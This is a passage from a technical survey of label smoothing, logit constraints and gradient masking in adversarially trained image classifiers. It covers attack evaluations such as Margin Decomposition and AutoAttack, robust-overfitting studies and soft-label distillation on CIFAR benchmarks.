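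Under AutoAttack, the three defences score within 0.2 points of one another and about eight points below standard adversarial training, so their apparent gain in robustness becomes a loss. They are still more accurate on ordinary images. The lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy for adversarial vertex mixup is 46.4%, under an attack that Naseer and colleagues designed.

The remaining accuracy of about 36% probably comes from the one-step adversarial examples, since label smoothing alone left almost none at this budget. It is doubtful that the softened labels added anything, because Wang and Zhang's one-step network with one-hot labels kept 43.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, although nobody tested that network against a stronger attack.

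### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues traced the failure of PGD to the way the margin loss combines two goals. The attacker wants to raise the highest wrong logit, $z_{\max}$, and lower the correct one, $z_y$, so the gradient is a sum:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max}-z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

If the two parts of the gradient point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one would lead to an adversarial example. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients.

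In their one-dimensional example, the input is a single number $x$, which starts at 0 and can move by at most 2 either way. Class 1 is correct, and the attack succeeds if $z_2$ overtakes $z_1$. Logits such as these behave as they describe:

| $x$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit $z_1$ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong logit $z_2$ | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Margin loss $z_2 - z_1$ | 1 | −2.5 | −2 | −1 | −0.75 |

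Around 0, the correct logit $z_1$ falls steeply to the right, while the wrong logit $z_2$ rises gently to the left. An attack on the margin loss follows the steeper slope to the right and stops at 2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that only raised $z_2$ would move left and succeed at −2, even though $z_1$ also rises on the way and the margin loss falls at first. Ma and colleagues found a real image like this for the adversarial interpolation network. The margin loss was flat in the direction that lowered the correct logit but rose sharply in the opposite direction.

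A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and the two parts may conflict on some and agree on others. To measure the overall imbalance, Ma and colleagues defined the gradient imbalance ratio. They keep only the pixel values on which the two parts have opposite signs, and split them into a set $s_1$ where $\nabla z_{\max}$ is larger in size and a set $s_2$ where $\nabla(-z_y)$ is larger. Then

$$r_j = \big\|\nabla_{x_{s_j}}(z_{\max}-z_y)\big\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{GIR} = \max\Big\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\,\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big\}$$

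Suppose an image has three pixel values. For the first, the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$ are −1 and 4, so the gradient of $-z_y$ is larger in magnitude, by 3. For the second, they are 2 and −1, so the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is larger, by 1. The third is excluded because both gradients are positive. The ratio is 3/1 = 3, and a balanced image would have a ratio of 1.

The ratio describes the gradient at the original image and can fall once the attack moves away from that image, so it does not measure robustness. MART, an adversarially trained network, had a higher ratio than two other defences but was 11 and 34 points more accurate than they were under Ma and colleagues' attack.

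A more direct test was to attack with only one part of the margin loss. With 20-step PGD, raising only $z_{\max}$ fooled a standard adversarially trained network less often than the full loss did, as expected from an attack that uses half the information. On the three smoothed defences and one other, it succeeded more often than the full loss. Cross-entropy did about as well on these networks as lowering $z_y$ alone, which suggests that the correct logit dominated the cross-entropy loss too.

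Ma and colleagues attributed the imbalance to smoothing making the wrong logits uniform, which shrinks their gradients. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The cross-entropy gradient sums to zero over the classes, so training does little to change the average logit, and the usual penalty on large weights pulls that average towards zero. If the average is zero and there are ten classes, the nine wrong logits average $-z_y/9$, where $z_y$ is the correct logit. If smoothing keeps all nine near their average, each changes about a ninth as fast as the correct logit. The differences among the wrong logits, which an attacker would use to find the easiest class to reach, are small by comparison.

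### The Margin Decomposition attack

The attack that Ma and colleagues built on this idea has two stages. In the standard version, a run takes 100 steps:

1. The run starts at a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, it follows only one part of the margin loss. Alternate runs raise $z_{\max}$ and lower $z_y$.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, it follows the full margin loss from wherever the first stage ended.

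In each stage, the step size falls from $2\varepsilon$ to zero along a cosine curve. The attack keeps the best point it finds. A second version targets each wrong class in turn and replaces $z_{\max}$ with that class's logit.

Ma and colleagues compared the first version with four earlier untargeted attacks: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, Output Diversified Initialization and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. They counted a defence as susceptible to imbalanced gradients if their attack lowered its accuracy by more than two points below the best of these four. Six of the 17 defences met that condition:

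| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | Best of the four earlier attacks | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) | 47.96% | 46.39% | 43.82% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 19.36% | 17.32% |

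The last three do not use label smoothing. Sensible adversarial training stops each training attack once the loss reaches a set level, and MMA stops it as soon as the network makes a mistake. Ma and colleagues suspect that both methods therefore push the wrong classes towards equal probabilities. JARN-AT1 trains the network's input gradients to resemble natural images. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, and two other defences fell below it, at 1.96 and 1.73 points.

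The imbalance may not be what defeats PGD, because Ma and colleagues' attack differs from ordinary PGD in its step size as well as its loss. Their PGD runs used steps of 0.8/255, a twentieth of the $2\varepsilon$ with which Margin Decomposition begins, and their tests showed that a large first step made their attack clearly more effective. Results from attacks that target each wrong class in turn also suggest that step size matters. On the adversarial interpolation network, the MultiTargeted attack with small steps left 66.30% accuracy, while Auto-PGD, which also begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, left 37.53% with the targeted DLR loss. Splitting the loss gained nothing further, since the targeted version of Margin Decomposition left 37.54%.

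Other results do support the split. The test with $z_{\max}$ alone changed only the loss. When Ma and colleagues put their two-stage loss into the gradient-free SPSA attack, with the same number of samples and iterations, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation and from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering. Both causes probably contribute, and large steps aimed at one class at a time seem to solve most of the problem.

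Restarts strengthened the attack surprisingly little. On 1,000 test images, 100 runs of 400 steps left 70.70% accuracy for adversarial interpolation and 64.10% for feature scattering, two to five points less than a 40-step attack left. Restarts had removed most of the remaining accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' digit classifier trained with logit squeezing, but the step size in that attack was two-thirds of the perturbation budget, compared with a quarter here.

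The usual warning signs of gradient masking were also absent. Ma and colleagues ran Athalye and colleagues' checks on the three smoothed defences and on sensible adversarial training. On all four, PGD succeeded more often than FGSM and SPSA, and transfer attacks succeeded on only about a tenth of images. An unbounded attack succeeded on every image, and a search of 100,000 random points per image found nothing that PGD had missed. Wang and Zhang's reassuring transfer test was therefore accurate, but it could not detect this problem.

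AutoAttack exposed this weakness without being adapted. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own Margin Decomposition attacks, accuracy fell by at most another 0.40 percentage points on any of the 17 defences, and on adversarial interpolation it rose slightly, from 36.46% to 36.55%. Developers who already run the complete AutoAttack therefore gain little from Margin Decomposition.

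### Direct tests of the smoothing

The four defences differ from standard adversarial training in several ways at once, so their results cannot isolate the effect of label smoothing. Ma and colleagues therefore trained networks that differed only in the smoothing. Without adversarial examples, smoothing of 0.5, which had caused PGD but not Margin Decomposition to overestimate robustness, sharply raised the gradient imbalance ratio. With standard multi-step adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The ratio rose less with adversarial training, perhaps because adversarial examples push the network towards particular wrong classes and keep their logits from becoming uniform.

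Naseer and colleagues went further and built a defence meant to look robust without being so. They called it Mask-AT. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to $\eta\varepsilon$ to every pixel.
2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy image.
3. Clip the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
4. Train on it with a smoothed label that gives the correct class $1-\delta$.

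They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD. Without smoothing, more noise raised accuracy on ordinary images but lowered it under attack, to 0% at $\eta = 6$. They then kept $\eta$ at 6 and increased the smoothing. At $\delta = 0.75$, accuracy under the same attack was about 75%. When they replaced the single training step with ten, most of the effect disappeared.

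The noise explains why the unsmoothed network had no robustness. At $\eta = 6$, it moves two-thirds of the pixels by more than $2\varepsilon$ before the FGSM step. If that step has size $\varepsilon$, clipping puts each of those pixels at the same edge of the perturbation budget whichever way FGSM moved it. The training perturbations are therefore mostly random noise, and Mask-AT is closer to Shafahi and colleagues' combination of noise and smoothing than to adversarial training. With ten steps, the training attack can probably undo the noise.

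The experiment shows that heavy smoothing can produce scores like those of feature scattering without the robustness those scores imply. It is weaker evidence that smoothing produced feature scattering's own scores, because in that method the random start stays within the budget and the gradient step has much more influence on the training image.

### An attack guided by a second network

Naseer and colleagues used a surrogate, a second network without masked gradients, to find the adversarial examples that PGD missed. An ordinary transfer attack computes the whole perturbation on the surrogate, so part of the perturbation exploits quirks specific to that network. Their guided attack uses both networks at every step.

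Write $f$ and $h$ for the logits of the attacked network and the surrogate, $x'$ for the current image and $S$ for the cosine similarity between two lists of logits. One part of the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{dir}} = -\log\frac{e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}{e^{S(f(x),\,f(x'))}+e^{S(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}$$

This falls as the attacked network's logits move away from those for the original image and towards the surrogate's. The other part, $\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}$, is the cross-entropy for the correct class, computed on the rescaled logits

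$$\frac{f(x')\circ h(x')}{\|f(x')\|_2}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Dividing by the length removes the small scale that smoothing gives the logits, and multiplying by $h$ gives more weight to classes on which the surrogate has large logits. The attack maximises $\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}-\ell_{\mathrm{dir}}$ with signed steps of 2/255 and no restarts. The surrogate was usually a network trained with a light version of TRADES, although an ordinary network also worked if the attack had more steps.

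The multiplication has an odd side effect. If both networks give a class a negative logit, the product is positive, so a class that both reject can look likely in the rescaled scores. The attack still works well in practice:

| Dataset and training | 100-step PGD, cross-entropy | 100-step PGD, margin loss | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
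| CIFAR-10, adversarial vertex mixup | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Mask-AT | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training with smoothing | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial vertex mixup | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Mask-AT | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training with smoothing | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |

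The results on CIFAR-100 are the most damaging. Zhang and Wang claimed that their feature scattering network had twice the accuracy of standard adversarial training there under PGD. Almost none of that accuracy remained under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss, which reduced it to 3.0%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 44.8%, so a test that used only cross-entropy would have missed the weakness.

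Naseer and colleagues say their attack matches AutoAttack in much less time, taking 87 minutes on CIFAR-10 instead of 682. Their 40.9% for feature scattering is about four points above the 36.65% that Ma and colleagues measured with AutoAttack, although the guided attack lowered accuracy to 36.0% when it used a smaller surrogate. The 46.4% for adversarial vertex mixup may therefore be a loose upper bound. It is slightly higher than the 44.7% for standard adversarial training under the same attack, but a full AutoAttack evaluation could easily reverse that order.

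### Small gradients do not explain the failure

Naseer and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the masking. Their first proposition states that smoothing weakens the gradients that update the network. Writing the cross-entropy gradient for each logit as predicted probability minus target, they claim that, for every class $i$ and every $\delta$ above 0,

$$p_i - \hat y_i < p_i - y_i$$

where $y$ is the one-hot target and $\hat y$ the smoothed one. For a wrong class this is true, because the target rises from 0 to $\delta/(K-1)$. For the correct class the target falls from 1 to $1-\delta$, so the inequality runs the other way.

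Perhaps they meant the size of the gradient and not its signed value, but that version fails too. Suppose that a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and each of nine wrong classes 0.01, with $\delta = 0.75$:

| Class | One-hot target | Smoothed target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.91 − 1 = −0.09 | 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 |
| Each wrong class | 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 | 0.01 − 0.083 = −0.073 |

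With smoothing, both gradients are about seven times larger and have the opposite sign, because training now pushes the network to be less confident. For the correct class, smoothing shrinks the gradient only when the predicted probability is below $1-\delta/2$.

These are also training gradients, whereas an attacker normally computes the loss with the one-hot label, regardless of how the network was trained. On a network that matches its targets at $\delta = 0.75$, the attacker's gradient for the correct logit is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, compared with −0.01 on an ordinary network that is 99% confident. Smoothing can still shrink the gradient with respect to the pixels by making the logits change more slowly, but the proposition doesn't prove this.

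A sign-based attack such as PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so tiny gradients would not stop it unless some round to zero, as they did in distilled networks. Wang and Zhang overlooked this when they suggested that an attack on a network with very small gradients would probably fail however many steps it took, although their own attacks used only the signs. Gradients that are small relative to the logit gap, as in Shafahi and colleagues' estimate, do protect a network, but that would be real robustness, which better attacks would not remove.

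Wang and Zhang's own measurements show that gradient size is a poor guide to robustness. On CIFAR-10, the average squared gradient was 2.3 for an undefended network, 0.022 for a standard adversarially trained one and 0.0098 for theirs, measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They acknowledged that adversarially trained networks could not be ranked by robustness using such figures. Under AutoAttack, their released network was almost eight points less accurate than the standard adversarially trained one.

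## Smoothing added to full adversarial training, 2020 to 2026

Most of the masking in Naseer and colleagues' deliberately misleading defence disappeared with multi-step training, so this is a fairer setting for testing whether softened labels add real robustness. Heavy smoothing doesn't seem to add any, since Ma and colleagues' gain at $\alpha = 0.5$ vanished under their stronger attack. Results for lighter smoothing are slightly better.

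### Light smoothing under PGD and AutoAttack

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings behind 21 published versions of adversarial training and found them so inconsistent that differences between the methods could easily come from the settings. They then varied one setting at a time on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and everything else fixed. For label smoothing, they trained a small network (ResNet-18) and a large one (WideResNet-34-10) at five levels. They attacked each with 10-step PGD, restarted five times, and with the standard AutoAttack. The rows below the first give the change in percentage points:

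| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | +0.46 | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.55 |
| 0.2 | +0.64 | +0.69 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| 0.3 | +0.76 | +0.73 | +0.95 | +0.51 |
| 0.4 | +0.55 | +0.32 | +1.03 | +0.52 |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about 0.2 points of the unsmoothed networks. All the changes under AutoAttack were positive, unlike those from smoothing without adversarial training. But on the WideResNet, the gain under PGD kept growing as the labels became softer, while the gain under AutoAttack peaked at smoothing of 0.2. At 0.4, the AutoAttack gain was only about half the PGD gain. This could be the beginning of the masking that Ma and colleagues saw at 0.5, and Pang and colleagues themselves warned that smoothing needs careful evaluation for this reason.

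They attribute the gain to better-calibrated confidence. An adversarially trained network classifies only 80% to 85% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a target of 100% for the correct class trains it to be more confident than its accuracy justifies. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

Gains this small could be due to chance, because two networks trained identically apart from the random seed also differ in robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues did not repeat the smoothing runs, but they trained one TRADES network five times and got a standard deviation of 0.10 points under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 0.24 at the nearly identical budget of 0.031. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 ten times and reported a spread of ±0.23 points. If that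 is a standard deviation and applies here too, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.23 \approx 0.33$. A gain would then have to exceed about 0.65 points, or two standard deviations, to be distinguishable from seed variation, and only three of the eight gains in the table do.

The eight gains are more convincing together, with an average of 0.55 points. They are not independent, because the four for each architecture use the same unsmoothed network as their baseline, and an unlucky run of that network would inflate all four. Allowing for this, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it is roughly three standard deviations above zero. Light smoothing therefore probably helped in this set-up, by about half a point. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed spread. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding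 the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, measured ±0.63 points across three adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, which would make the same average unremarkable. They took their networks from the 40th pass through the training data instead of choosing the best point for each, which may explain the larger spread.

The gain also shrank when Pang and colleagues combined smoothing with other improvements. With a smoother activation function, Softplus, smoothing of 0.1 added 0.31 points under AutoAttack on the WideResNet-34-10, and smoothing of 0.2 added 0.21. On a network twice as wide, the changes were +0.02 and −0.25. Smoothing of 0.1 added 0.44 points to FastAT and 0.25 to FreeAT, two forms of adversarial training that need less compute. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

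Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a far greater effect than smoothing. The surveyed papers used three different strengths. Raising it from $1\times10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$ increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, about seven times the best gain from smoothing. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would miss the effect. Researchers who added smoothing and also copied their weight decay from a different codebase could easily attribute the whole difference to smoothing.

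### Smoothing the labels of extra images

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out which details of adversarial training matter. Their final test combined Auto-PGD on two losses with their own MultiTargeted attack. In half of the experiments, they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a much larger collection. A classifier trained without adversarial training labelled these photographs, inevitably getting some wrong.

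Softened targets look like a natural remedy for wrong labels, because they keep the network from becoming certain of a mistake. Gowal and colleagues expected this benefit and did not find it. They smoothed either the labels of the extra images or those of the original CIFAR-10 images, while the training attack continued to use one-hot labels. Robust accuracy was:

| Smoothing | Extra images smoothed | CIFAR-10 labels smoothed, with extra images | CIFAR-10 labels smoothed, no extra images |
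|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.41% | 58.41% | 50.80% |
| 0.01 | 57.97% | 58.86% | 50.65% |
| 0.02 | 57.98% | 58.46% | 51.13% |
| 0.05 | 57.65% | 58.34% | 50.91% |
| 0.1 | 57.72% | 58.66% | 50.26% |
| 0.2 | 58.10% | 58.89% | 51.25% |

They concluded that smoothing the extra labels is harmful, although the size of the harm follows no clear pattern. The spread between runs with extra images was ±0.25 points, so no single result in that column is decisive. But all five are below the baseline, by 0.53 points on average, and the baseline is an average of ten runs, so a small real loss is more likely than chance. The cause is unclear, but the labelling classifier may have been right often enough that softening its labels threw away more information than it protected.

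Gowal and colleagues found that smoothing the original labels had only minor effects, with no clear trend. Without extra images, smoothing of 0.1 gave the worst result, half a point below the baseline, but with them it gave a slight gain. This inconsistency is evidence against a real benefit at 0.1. Smoothing of 0.2 gave gains of 0.45 and 0.48 points, close to what Pang and colleagues measured, but it was also the best of five levels both with and without extra images. Testing only 0.2 would therefore have suggested a consistent improvement.

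Other changes gave larger gains. Averaging the network's weights during training added about 1.4 points without extra images, and the TRADES loss added 1.1. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues set new AutoAttack records on CIFAR-10 (57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them) using networks that combined TRADES, weight averaging, a larger architecture and a different activation function, but not label smoothing.

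### A bounded function before the softmax

A developer can also limit the logits through the architecture, without changing the labels or the loss. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) first considered the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the last layer produces a score $u$ for each class, the logit becomes $\gamma\tanh(u)$, so its size can never exceed the scale $\gamma$.

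This did not make networks robust. The tangent approaches its limits without reaching them, so training with one-hot labels keeps pushing the scores $u$ towards infinity. The logits stay small while the network underneath behaves much like an ordinary one. In the experiments, networks with small logits but large scores were easy to fool, further evidence that small logits alone do not protect a network.

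Kanai and colleagues therefore designed a function that turns back:

$$g(u) = 2\big(u\,\sigma(u) + \sigma(u) - u\,\sigma(u)^2\big) - 1, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function looks like the tangent near zero, but it peaks at about 1.2 when $u \approx 2.4$, then slowly declines towards 1. Negative inputs give the same values with the opposite sign. The loss is now lowest at a finite score, with the correct logit at $1.2\gamma$ and every wrong one at $-1.2\gamma$, a gap of about $2.4\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ and ten classes, label smoothing of 0.5 produces the same gap, so the two methods have almost the same target outputs on the training images. If the network learns $\gamma$ during training, $\gamma$ becomes large and the benefit disappears.

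The decline beyond the peak could mislead an attacker, since the slope there has the wrong sign. To test this, Kanai and colleagues replaced the function with the tangent in a trained network, computed PGD attacks on the modified network and applied them to the original. With adversarial training, these attacks did no better than ordinary PGD. This rules out one source of masking but is little evidence against others, because the rest of the network was the same in both versions.

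They also used the gradient-free SPSA and Square Attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained networks had the following accuracy:

| Network and attack | No logit method | Squeezing | Smoothing | Bounded function | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SPSA | 56.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.7% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-18, Square Attack | 54.5% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 53.8% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, SPSA | 60.6% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 61.3% |
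| WideResNet-34-10, Square Attack | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 59.4% |

The bounded function ranks first in three of the four rows and last in the fourth. On ResNet-18, it raised accuracy by two points under SPSA but lowered it by almost one point under Square Attack, the more effective attack. Squeezing and smoothing changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.1 points.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the logit methods. Kanai and colleagues tuned each method's strength separately for each attack, training one network per setting, without setting aside validation images. The plain network had no strength to tune. Picking the best of five otherwise identical networks raises the expected result by about 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.3 points if the standard deviation is 0.25. This could explain much of the gain from squeezing or smoothing, but not the two-point gain under SPSA.

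A larger problem is that these attacks give only loose upper bounds on robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues also ran RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the network's decisions. It left their unsmoothed WideResNet-34-10 with 60.07% accuracy, compared with 52.19% under AutoAttack. If an attack misses adversarial examples for about eight images in every hundred, a difference of one or two points between networks may only reflect which images it missed.

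The results without adversarial training are a stronger example of the same point. A WideResNet-34-10 trained only with label smoothing kept 38.4% accuracy under Square Attack, and Kanai and colleagues took this and similar results as evidence that constraining the logits does more than obscure the gradients. Fu and colleagues had already reduced a heavily smoothed network of the same architecture to 0.15% by using better starting points for their attack. The two networks may have had different amounts of smoothing, but Square Attack's 5,000 random queries are clearly not enough to establish that such a network is robust.

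To investigate a possible mechanism, Kanai and colleagues measured the operator norms of the convolution layers, which limit how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The average for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 17.1, and the bounded function reduced it to 4.4. However, smaller norms are weak evidence of a less sensitive network, because a separate normalisation step rescales each convolution's output. Halving a layer's weights would therefore halve its operator norm but leave the network's output almost unchanged. Kanai and colleagues call it an open question why small logits might help.

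### Robust overfitting

Pang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both stopped training early or kept the best version of each network because of robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied in detail in 2020. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising until the end, but accuracy on attacked test images peaks, often soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, and then declines. Long runs usually do little harm in ordinary training.

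Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) give a typical case in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), and its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then declined. The decline was much milder with a perturbation budget of 2/255 than with larger ones. More training images do not remove the problem. Gowal and colleagues used 500,000 extra photographs and still lost 1.43 points when they doubled training from 400 to 800 epochs, even though they kept the best version from each run.

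Pang and colleagues point to benchmarks in which early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the proposed improvements to basic adversarial training. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, however, TRADES still did better than basic adversarial training when both stopped early. A claim that soft labels improve adversarial training therefore needs robustness figures for both the best and the last version of the network. Improving only the last version may save the developer from choosing a stopping point, but it does not produce a more robust network than early stopping would.

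### Targets from a teacher or from earlier outputs

The soft labels that researchers use against robust overfitting usually differ from image to image. In adversarial training with distillation, a teacher network supplies them. Unlike defensive distillation, this method still trains on multi-step attacks. With $x'$ for the attacked image, $f$ for the network in training and $f_0$ for the teacher, the loss is

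$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')/T,\; f_0(x')/T\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy with the one-hot label, KL measures how far apart the two networks' predicted probabilities are, $T$ is a temperature and $\lambda$ sets the balance. At $T=1$, with the usual form of KL, this is equivalent to training on the target

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y} + \lambda\, p_0(x')$$

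where $\mathbf{y}$ is the one-hot label and $p_0$ the teacher's probabilities. Label smoothing uses the same formula with equal probabilities in place of $p_0$. Temporal ensembling, a related method, needs no teacher, because it averages the network's own predictions for the image from earlier in training.

The best-known result comes from Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2021). Wei and colleagues cite it as evidence that soft labels help, reporting that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41% to 48%, but they do not name the attack. Seven points is far more than the variation between training runs. However, Gowal and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues also averaged the network's weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the soft labels. Weight averaging itself helps against overfitting. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, it kept robust accuracy near its peak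 for about 25 epochs.

Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with one-hot labels and early stopping, had 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. The starting figure of 41% is low enough that it probably describes a network at the end of a long run. If so, early stopping alone might have recovered most of the same seven points, though the tests would have to match to be confident of this.

### Features that several classes share

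Wei and colleagues offer an explanation for both robust overfitting and the benefit of soft labels. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. Some features indicate only one class, while others, which Wei and colleagues call cross-class features, are useful for several. Wheels, for example, are useful for both the automobile and truck classes.

The hypothesis divides adversarial training into two phases. While the loss is still high, the network learns both features shared between classes and features specific to one class, because both lower the loss. Later, the shared features start to raise it. For example, wheels on an automobile also raise the truck logit, and training with one-hot labels penalises any probability assigned to truck. The network then relies more on class-specific features and memorised training images. On this account, robust accuracy on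 test images declines because wheels had helped the network distinguish automobiles from classes without them, such as birds and frogs.

A small calculation shows how the label affects this. Suppose the network gives an attacked picture of an automobile a probability of 0.90 for automobile and 0.08 for truck. The gradient for the truck logit, predicted probability minus target, is then:

| Label | Target for truck | Gradient for the truck logit |
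|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0.08 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Soft label with 0.08 for truck | 0.08 | 0 |

With the one-hot label, training pushes the truck logit down, which weakens the contribution of the wheels. A teacher whose labels reflect the resemblance to a truck can remove this pressure entirely. Uniform smoothing barely reduces it, because it spreads the probability over frogs and ships as well. If the hypothesis is right, label smoothing should reduce robust overfitting less than a good teacher, even when both take the same amount of probability from the correct class.

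To test the hypothesis, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly a network uses its features for different classes. For an image $x$ from class $i$, the contribution of feature $j$ to that class's logit is $g_j(x)W_{ij}$, where $g_j(x)$ is the feature's value and $W_{ij}$ its weight. They collected these contributions for attacked test images and averaged them within each class to get one list, $A_i$. They then added up the positive similarities between the lists:

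$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\,0\right)$$

A high score means that the network relies on many of the same features for different classes. In ordinary adversarial training, the score rose between epoch 70 and the peak at epoch 108, then fell substantially by epoch 200. With a distillation teacher, the best and last versions had about the same score. Wei and colleagues report that the best version used more shared features than the overfitted one across several datasets, architectures and types of budget. They also prove, for a simplified model of the data, that a larger training budget makes the network more likely to stop using shared features, which fits the worse overfitting at larger budgets.

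These measurements fit the hypothesis well but don't show what causes what. A network that memorises its training images may lose shared features as a side effect, and distillation could prevent both by making memorisation harder. Wei and colleagues' illustrations, in which the best version attends to a whole car and the last version only to its roof, are a few examples chosen because the last version got them wrong. A stronger test would change only the labels, for instance by giving the teacher's probability for truck to a random wrong class.

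Seguin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, but they wanted to find out what makes an adversarially trained network's outputs special, and they trained their students only on ordinary images. Earlier work had found that a student can acquire much of such a teacher's robustness by imitating its outputs, without seeing any adversarial examples. Their teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 41.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

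Seguin and colleagues then altered the teacher's outputs in two ways. One kept the highest few logits and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. The other also kept the highest few but replaced the rest with their average. If only the top logit is kept, this second change amounts to label smoothing with a different strength for each image. They found that even slight changes of either kind could reduce the student's robustness or remove it entirely. The robustness therefore depended on which wrong classes the teacher gave higher probabilities, as Wei and colleagues' account would predict. The effect is probably weaker in adversarial training, where most of the robustness comes from the attacked images and the labels only add to it.

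The teacher's confidence also varied between images in a way that no fixed penalty could reproduce. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images of each class by confidence. Between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, 11.8% of images differed in position by more than half the list, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Both kinds of network label most images of frogs correctly, for example, but they differ in which ones they label most confidently. Seguin and colleagues therefore thought a simple logit regulariser was unlikely to produce a robust network.

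## Penalties on input gradients and curvature, 2017 to 2026

Label smoothing and the logit penalties constrain a network's outputs at the training images. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how fast those outputs change as the pixels change, and a developer can penalise that rate directly. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun did so in 1992 to improve generalisation. In 2017, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed the same idea as a defence against adversarial examples. Their input-gradient regularisation minimises

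$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\big\|_2^2$$

Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradients of the logits instead of the gradient of the loss:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_k \big\|\nabla_x z_k(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel. Neither method computes attacks, but each training step has to differentiate a gradient.

The choice between loss and logits matters because, with one-hot targets $y_k$, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients:

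$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

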